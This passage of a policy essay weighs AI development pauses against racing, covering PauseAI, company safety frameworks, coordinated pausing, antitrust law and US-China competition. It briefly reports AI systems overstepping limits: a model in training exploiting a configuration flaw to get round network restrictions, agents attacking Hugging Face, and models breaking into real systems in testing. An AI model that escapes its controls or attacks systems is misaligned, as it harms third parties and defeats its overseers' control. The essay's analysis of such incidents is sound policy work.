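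Nora Belrose, who argued against any pause, expected one to favor less cautious researchers and governments as well as less cautious companies. She predicted that illegal labs would rent computing power in countries that hadn't paused, and would put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to foreign labs, perhaps by working remotely, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily to get ahead during it.

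Belrose had no comparable pause to test these predictions on. The prediction about researchers is plausible, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has more reason to leave. But a foreign lab short of chips would gain less from extra staff than a well-equipped one, and a government could forbid its residents to work remotely for foreign AGI projects. To enforce the ban, it would have to monitor what researchers did at home, which again raises Dean Ball's worry about the controls a pause would need.

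Some participants wanted to avoid the selection effect by choosing the right moment to pause. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading company keeps going until just before AI becomes dangerous, then uses its lead for safety research. In the example above, A could stop for up to six months and still finish before B. A single company could do this without anyone else's agreement, and *Pause For Thought* notes that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something like it.

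Timing a pause is difficult because A has to know both when its next model will be dangerous and how far behind B is. If A believes it has a six-month lead but really has three, a five-month pause lets B win. A can guard against this by pausing for much less time than its lead seems to allow, but that leaves less time for safety research.

David Manheim preferred regulation. He proposed an agency that would approve small or trivial AI systems with little scrutiny and examine new frontier models for signs of danger, such as an ability to hack computers. Such an agency could bind every company in its country, including the careless ones. The selection effect would remain between countries, and Manheim proposed export controls on chips bound for countries that neither co-operated with the regulators nor set up their own.

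### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI concedes some of this. It notes that people who were quite worried about AI founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and says we are in a way lucky that the biggest companies have safety as part of their culture. A pause might give many less safety-minded companies time to catch up. PauseAI replies that this would be a fair concern if the pause had a fixed end date, but the pause it proposes would last until developers could prove that AI was safe to build, so nobody should be building unsafe AI afterwards.

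This reply works well for companies that the pause covers. If a treaty bound both A and C, C might spend five years catching up with A but would gain little, because it still couldn't train an AGI until somebody had shown how to make one safe.

Making the pause open-ended solves the problem of a careless company that obeys it, but makes the problem worse if the company doesn't obey. A careless company in a country that never signed, or one working in secret, won't wait for proof of safety, and every extra year of the pause helps it.

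The treaty also has a smaller gap. Even if researchers learned how to build safe AGI, a careless company might ignore the method if it was slow or expensive. PauseAI partly anticipates this, since it wants systems for careful and democratic development in place before the pause ends. Those systems would need a permanent way to stop a company that skipped the safety work.

PauseAI considers a related objection, that a complete halt would hold back safety research until someone who cared about neither safety nor the pause built a dangerous AI. PauseAI therefore proposes letting regulators approve some training runs so that researchers could learn from bigger models. That would speed up safety research, but the time available for it would still depend on how soon someone outside the pause built a dangerous AI.

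### Bostrom's list of ways to fail

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers the interests of people alive now, who will all eventually die without some great medical advance, and finds that they should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe.

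He also lists ways a pause could backfire, several of which are forms of selection. Development might go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less co-operative states. Some parties to an agreement might cheat. Governments might exempt national security, which would shift AI work from civilian companies to the military. This last possibility is easy to overlook because the exempt projects would belong to governments that had signed the treaty, and outsiders would find them especially hard to inspect.

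Supporters of a pause can reply that these are all failed pauses, and that they are asking for one that works. But campaigners can't control what politicians do with their demands, and PauseAI itself expects a compromise, so it matters how likely each result is.

In the three-company example, a global pause cuts the risk from 10% to zero, while a pause by A alone raises it to 20%. A campaign would therefore reduce the expected risk only if it was more likely to produce a global pause than to stop A alone. If the likely failure was a pause by both A and B, a global pause would have to be more than three times as likely as that failure. (This treats a global pause as perfectly safe for ever, which is generous to the campaign.)

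### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic now uses the selection effect to explain its own rules. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced them with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

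Anthropic explains this more fully in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The company says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer study safety or benefit the public. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

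Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that had helped double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will do so only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
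- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make this argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead is close to a surgical pause, and the lead is just as hard to measure. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries people who fear a non-cooperative developer. Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before either promise takes effect, so a competitor could prevent both from applying by publishing nothing.

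Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it could still pause in other circumstances whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and it adds in the current policy that it would "strongly consider" one. These statements have some value if Anthropic's leaders are as cautious as they say, but a rival can't rely on them as it could have on a firm commitment.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, however, that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections under the new policy. Anthropic also promised to report regularly on the overall risk from its models, and to match competitors' precautions if those were more effective and cost about the same.

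A very high standard of security against model theft is one of the measures that Anthropic now recommends only for the whole industry. The case for waiting for the rest of the industry is mixed. If several companies have equally dangerous models, thieves can steal from the one with the worst security, so one company's efforts achieve little. But if Anthropic has the best model, better security at Anthropic keeps that model away from careless developers whatever its competitors do.

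### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. When OpenAI introduced it, the company said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

The company attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly announce the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

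In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. Three months later, OpenAI was rewriting it because the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The clause about rivals may therefore change.

### Can every company wait for the others?

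Critics worry that conditions like these give every company an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Suppose that A, B and C each promise to hold back a dangerous model if there is strong evidence that the other two are careful. If all three start out careful, the promises help keep them careful, because a company that becomes careless also releases the other two from their promises. But if all three start out careless, none of them has to become careful first. They could all stay careless until one of them built AGI, without breaking a promise. This is the coordination game described earlier, with companies in place of countries.

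A clause like OpenAI's could also let standards fall step by step. If A's safeguards score 80 out of 100, B's score 70, and C releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 20, B could drop to 40 and still be more protective than C. A could then point to B and drop to 50. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk should prevent this, but B can argue that once C's model is available, a second one adds little danger. Each company would also decide for itself whether its own weaker safeguards were justified.

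An unconditional promise also won't reassure anybody if everyone expects the company to abandon it as soon as a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic may be more likely to keep its narrower commitments, and it hopes they will help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom" if other companies show that they are careful too.

Conditions can also start a pause instead of postponing one. David Krueger's proposal begins with company leaders committing to stop if others do. A company that tells named rivals "we will stop on the day that you stop" is making an offer they can accept. Anthropic's policy contains no such offer, because its conditions concern how safe its competitors are and how far behind they are, not whether they would agree to stop. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions are met. If an outside body could decide this, companies would have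 fewer excuses for delaying a pause.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

Early in 2026, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. OpenAI then slowed down on its own several times in the second half of the year.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a model it was developing, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this and the attack on Hugging Face as signs of growing risk that made stronger safeguards more urgent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes what the company stopped in August.

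OpenAI stopped work again after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw, got round its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports how long the halt lasted. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
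|---|---|---|
| August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Many research projects involving Astra or hacking | Until they met a stricter security standard |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still holding it back on 18 November |

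These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work without a treaty, a law or a promise from its rivals. Some had conditions instead of end dates, as PauseAI's proposed pause would. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so a future pause could begin quickly.

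But the pauses were minor compared with the one campaigners want. Even if OpenAI had stopped all research during both the two-week pause and the 11-day halt, it would have lost 25 days, or about 12% of a seven-month lead over China. A company can accept that loss without trusting anybody, so the pauses are very weak evidence of whether it would stop for a year.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides preventing a global catastrophe. Its agents had attacked another company, and it needed to prevent another attack. The pauses therefore show how a company behaves after its own system has visibly gone wrong, but not whether it would pause over a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

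OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July and followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by November. These companies would presumably have released new models anyway, so outsiders cannot tell whether they gained from OpenAI's troubles.

The case also doesn't fit the selection effect very well. OpenAI wasn't the most cautious company in the safety grades described earlier, and Anthropic, which had a better grade, was one of the rivals that could benefit from its absence. If customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the leading developer might have become slightly more careful, though customers who moved to xAI would have had the opposite effect.

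The incidents suggest that selection could also work through monitoring. A company has to notice that its model has escaped before it can respond, so companies that monitor their models well will pause more often than those that don't. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that some of its models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to The Free Press Journal. A company that never checked would not have known it had a reason to slow down.

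### Coordinated pausing

A company that tests its models honestly can therefore end up behind one that doesn't. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would remove this disadvantage. When a frontier model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop working on that model and similar ones. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

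In the three-company example, if A discovered that its model could help people build biological weapons, B and C would also have to stop. A would keep its place in the race, so it would have less reason to avoid looking for such dangers. B and C would have a reason to help A fix the problem, because their own work would depend on it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- Companies publish their test results and pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
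- Companies sign a contract to pause together, with financial penalties for breaking it.
- One auditor tests every company's models and tells them all when to stop and when to resume.
- The law requires companies to run tests and pause, and a regulator enforces it.

They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and realistic, though they eventually want a legal requirement. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI labs should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is much easier to agree with that statement than to stop work because a competitor's model has failed a test.

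In OpenAI's September incident, the model escaped through a flaw in the company's own network, so Anthropic or Google could have said that its systems were different and that it had no reason to stop. But a model that can find such flaws might find different ones elsewhere. Companies would have to agree in advance on which models counted as similar, a question Alaga and Schuett leave open.

Competitors might also abuse the scheme. A leader could exaggerate a danger to stop rivals from catching up, and a company that had fallen behind could trigger a pause to gain time. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection to make such abuse riskier for companies that try it.

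Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that under voluntary pausing, a single company outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. In 2023 they thought worries about China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies feared their government's reaction to powerful language models and so had less incentive to build them. That reason is much weaker now, since Chinese labs release models that are only months behind the frontier. Their other reasons, that pauses would be short and that China lacked chips, have held up better.

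### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes a joint pause harder to arrange than a pause by one company. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade in the United States. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop developing better models, customers would have fewer products and the companies could save a lot of money, so a regulator might reasonably ask whether safety was the real purpose.

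Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, or a shared auditor could pass on the warnings so that competitors didn't have to talk to each other. They also recommend that companies avoid exchanging commercially sensitive information and that American companies consult the competition authorities. Alaga and Schuett aren't antitrust lawyers and don't claim to know whether a pausing agreement would be illegal, but they warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence if they find the agreement anticompetitive.

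Using an intermediary doesn't guarantee legal protection either. In 2013, an American court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. A safety auditor is very different from a retailer that wants higher prices, but signing separate contracts with an auditor wouldn't protect companies that had agreed on the plan among themselves.

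The law therefore makes it easiest for companies to pause separately, which is when the selection effect is strongest. Alaga and Schuett also advise participants not to retaliate against developers that refuse to join, so a private pact would have little power over the companies most likely to ignore it. Amodei has called for companies to co-ordinate the pace of progress, and they could ask for an exemption from the law, as other industries have done on matters of public importance. Even if an exemption let willing companies pause together, a legal requirement would still be needed to stop the rest.

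## Staying ahead as an alternative to a pause

Even if the law allowed American companies to pause together, many people who fear a non-cooperative developer would want them to continue, so that the side they trust more builds AGI first. This idea has shaped American policy for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI*.

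### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI will soon automate AI research, and superintelligence will follow quickly.
2. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage.
3. China could get there first, either by building enough data centres and power stations or by stealing American models.
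4. A dictatorship with superintelligence could defeat every rival and rule forever.
5. The United States and its allies must therefore win, and by a wide enough margin to have time for safety.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. He expects AI to compress decades of technical progress into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the coalition's much longer lead did.

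His last step separates him from people who simply want to go fast. If America were two years ahead, it could use some of that time to make its systems safe during the most dangerous period, but with a lead of only two months it would have to rush. Once it was clear that America would win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up its own project.

Aschenbrenner shares PauseAI's fear that the wrong people will build superintelligence, but the two disagree about whether the right people could build it safely if they had a lead of a year or two.

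### Racing without restraint

President Trump wants America to win the AI race but has shown much less interest in the safety margin. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he answered the slowdown proposals of September 2026 by stressing that America was ahead of China and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, he said the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. Leavy thought Trump's instinct was right (*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026).

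Trump has accepted some limits. His administration agreed to the channel for reporting AI incidents to China, and he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Neither measure would slow AI developers down.

Trump's slogan is true only if the winner can control what it has built. If that is nearly certain, there's little reason to slow down. If it isn't, a country can finish first and still lose everything, and Trump doesn't explain in his remarks how the United States would avoid that.

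### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants America to stay ahead and also to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he writes. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

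- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
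- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

The plan is an argument for staying ahead because of its part about China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thinks Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. He also thinks that if those projects did keep control of their systems, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants democracies to keep the largest lead they can, and to hold China back while they themselves slow down.

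The other company leaders, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, expressed general support for the essay, but TVN24 notes that they didn't comment specifically on its demands about China.

Amodei told CBS that the most important long-term measure would be for the main players to jointly limit the speed of progress. He said the "hardest dilemma" was that China or another country might refuse while Western companies slowed down, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

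In November, Amodei (2026) proposed an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to build better AI, and hold back models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also backs three bills aimed at restraining China. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he wants to limit China's remote access to data centres.

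### How much time the lead would buy

Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he also thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, and the two positions are hard to combine.

By the earlier estimates, the American lead is about seven months, or 13.5 months if Chinese labs lost everything they gain from following America. Only the longer lead would cover the low end of Amodei's range. Covering two years would require China to slow down too, or the American lead to grow much larger first.

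Amodei expects chip controls and action against copying to widen the lead over three to five years, but the swarm he fears could arrive within one year. The extra lead would probably come too late for the danger that prompted the essay, although it might help with whatever follows.

The numbers are less discouraging if safety research is the bottleneck. Seven months of concentrated work on a model that already shows the problem could achieve more than two years of work on a weaker one. Amodei similarly thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. This is a reasonable defence of a short, late slowdown, but it depends on the leader recognising when slowing down would be useful.

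A smaller lead would also be destabilising. Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028, one in which democracies have a "commanding lead" and one in which China is close behind, and calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising. The model by Armstrong and colleagues, described earlier, supports this.

### Whether racing makes rivals race

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* as a reply to Aschenbrenner and others who think racing is in a country's own interest. They grant for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and that it matters enormously who controls it. Their central objection is that a country's own actions help drive the race. When the United States races, China sees more reason to race and less reason to believe that both sides could hold back.

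They doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. Trump now talks openly about winning, but the signs of a Chinese sprint described earlier are mixed, so the two governments may still be able to avoid a race.

Defenders of racing can reply that Chinese companies want AGI for their own commercial reasons. Z.ai would be unlikely to cancel its plan for a self-training system because Anthropic slowed down. An American slowdown could still affect how much help such companies get from the Chinese state, which could give them far more chips and electricity than they can afford.

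The same worry applies to Amodei's more careful version. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises him for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. Export controls are an obvious example. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger.

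The objection about tone is weaker than the one about export controls. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Export controls hurt China whatever tone the Americans take.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also express their argument as numerical payoffs. On the view they oppose, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the added danger, and for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A country whose rival holds back then gets 3 whether it races or not.

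This doesn't quite defeat the case for racing. With these payoffs, a country still does better to race if its rival races (1 against 0), and no worse if its rival doesn't. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Restraint is the better choice only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that cooperation would bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact figures and to rely only on their order.

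### Whether the prize is worth having

The case for racing assumes that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, since coming second would otherwise be tolerable. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this assumption makes racing self-defeating, because the danger of pursuing AGI grows with the advantage it would bring. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, a rival that understands this has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. A system that powerful would also be catastrophic if it escaped, and would give whoever controlled it the power to end democracy in the winning country.

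This argument assumes that China will notice how close America is to AGI. If China didn't notice, it would have no reason to attack, but it would also have no reason to race, and much of the case for hurrying would disappear.

A better reply is that AGI could be very valuable without being decisive. A country might want a lead in cyber defence, for instance, much as it wants better aircraft, and its rivals wouldn't start a nuclear war over that. This is plausible, but anyone who argues it has to give up Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's "very survival" depends on winning, and a country that isn't fighting for survival can take fewer risks.

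Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require a much larger lead than anyone is likely to have. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. The usual answer is that AI could start improving itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this is when the leader would be most likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

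Bauschard makes a similar complaint about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, calling it "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, how large and how long it would last. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival had better robots, or lead in September and trail in October. A higher benchmark score also doesn't provide the minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines that drones need. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on, and wants it to keep enough capability to deter an attack.

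Bauschard is right that Amodei skips several steps between a better model and military domination, but this objection is strongest for AI like today's. An AGI that could do most of the work of engineers and officers would help with factories and supply lines too. Some of the American strengths Bauschard lists, such as having over ten times as many data centres as China, would then matter more.

He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then imagining it as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. That isn't entirely fair, since Amodei says Chinese projects would be dangerous whether they lost control of the AI or kept it. Amodei's argument is weaker where it assumes that American companies are preventing the same accidents, because he writes in the same essay that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have happened across the industry,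 including at Anthropic.

In *The hopium wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain a lasting advantage over its adversaries and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark called this a delusion because people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The coalition, he argued, would be racing to build something that would defeat it along with its adversaries. He wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, build AI tools they could control, and then press other countries to do the same.

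Amodei answers, in the second of his 2026 essays, that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Neither Amodei nor Tegmark has demonstrated his view, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts that democracies should coordinate but calls this only a beginning. It proposes a body with wider membership, working alongside the United Nations, to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That would give China a reason to see the rules as partly its own. The body would also need American support, which Trump has ruled out.

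### When racing is the lesser evil

Racing can still be the better choice if the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they think no real government could be certain. The table gives an example using the earlier formula and its values for harm (100 for losing control, 5 for an AGI that obeys the trusted country and 40 for one that obeys the rival). The other numbers are also illustrative.

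| What happens | Trusted country's chance of winning | Its risk of losing control | Rival's risk of losing control | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 20% | 30% | 30.8 |
| Only the rival races | 40% | 10% | 30% | 40.6 |
| Both hold back | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20.8 |

If the rival is sure to race, the trusted country does less harm by racing too, even though racing doubles its own risk of losing control. Racing would do more harm than not racing if it raised that risk above about 33%.

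The best outcome is for both countries to hold back. If the trusted country's restraint has at least an even chance of persuading the rival to slow down, restraint is the better choice. The disagreement between the two camps therefore depends heavily on how likely China is to slow down in response, which Americans have never really tested.

Amodei tries to avoid choosing between staying ahead and slowing down. In his version, a country slows down only as much as its lead allows, so it gives up some speed without its chance of winning falling to 40%. ChinaTalk's analysis, discussed earlier, suggests that a modest slowdown would shrink the lead less than people assume. Pacing is therefore attractive as long as the leader does slow down.

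### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead makes AGI safer only if the developer who has it uses it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a "safety range", the most capable AI it could build safely, and a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the frontier is to passing it. When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to stop. If it can't, it will run into the danger even though testing revealed it.

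Racing also leaves less time for safety research, as in Gan's model. A country that plans to race now and do the safety work later will therefore know less about safety at the critical moment.

There is now some evidence of a leading company using part of its lead for safety. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Diario TI, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100.

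The six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so it is more than a token gesture. It is also better evidence of deliberate restraint than OpenAI's pauses were, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an accident. But Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

Anthropic's own rule is also weaker than the law Amodei wants. Anthropic keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, whereas Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A company that made three such models a year would go 42 days without using its newest model in that research under Anthropic's rule, and 180 to 270 days under the proposed law. Anthropic evidently won't accept the longer wait unless its competitors have to.

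This makes sense for a company whose American rivals are only a few months behind. If Anthropic alone used America's lead over China to slow down, OpenAI or Google would overtake it. Amodei also admits that while leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, it speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, partly because Amodei accepts that Anthropic could still influence its rivals from second place.

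In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the leading company decide how fast to go. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. Amodei's conclusion is similar, since he now says voluntary measures aren't enough. The remaining question is what kind of law would hold the leader to its promise.

His proposed law would let regulators block a model that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can really measure the frontier, which would make the thresholds easy to dispute. A waiting period is cruder but harder to evade, because anyone can check whether 90 days have passed.

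The agency would also have to be willing to use its powers. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam worried that regulators would do too much, but in the United States of 2026 they seem at least as likely to do too little, because the agency would probably answer to a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins. If the agency reported that the best American model was unsafe and China was five months behind, he could decide there was no time to fix it.

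Congress could reduce this risk by writing the waiting period into law, so that a president couldn't waive it. An agreement with China would commit the leader more firmly, since breaking it would release the follower too. But a government that sees AGI as a weapon might exempt its own project from both. Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over AGI development before it is finished, and people whose job was to beat China would then decide whether to slow down.

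In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto compares frightened technology executives to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and fearless governments to President Harry Truman, who used it. Oppenheimer came to regret some of what the bomb led to, but by then it belonged to the government.

### The Manhattan Project

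In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a physicist and refugee from Hungary, had drafted most of it. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. Many of the physicists who joined the American project had fled the Nazis and were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb first.

Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and its authorities had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project the next month because its original purpose had gone. He is usually described as the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience.

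Everybody else kept working on the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Szilard and 69 colleagues had unsuccessfully petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them.

People who want America to win the race to AGI can find much support in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939, nobody could know that Germany would fail to build one, and a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the American effort. Once the Americans had the bomb, they held a monopoly for four years and didn't use it to conquer the world, which is some evidence that it matters who gets a dangerous technology first.

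Critics point out that the Manhattan Project, begun out of fear of a German atomic bomb, didn't stop when its leaders learned that Germany wasn't racing to build one. The project had cost about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people, and acquired new purposes. It didn't continue simply out of momentum, since the United States was still at war with Japan. But the case shows that people can keep racing after their original reason for doing so disappears. If American intelligence found that China had no serious plan to build AGI, someone would still have to be willing to act on that finding.

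The years after the war are a closer test of Amodei's idea, because the United States did try to turn its lead into an agreement. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The United States would give up its own bombs only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and refused. A similar dispute could easily arise if the United States asked China to accept limits on AI while American companies kept the best models.

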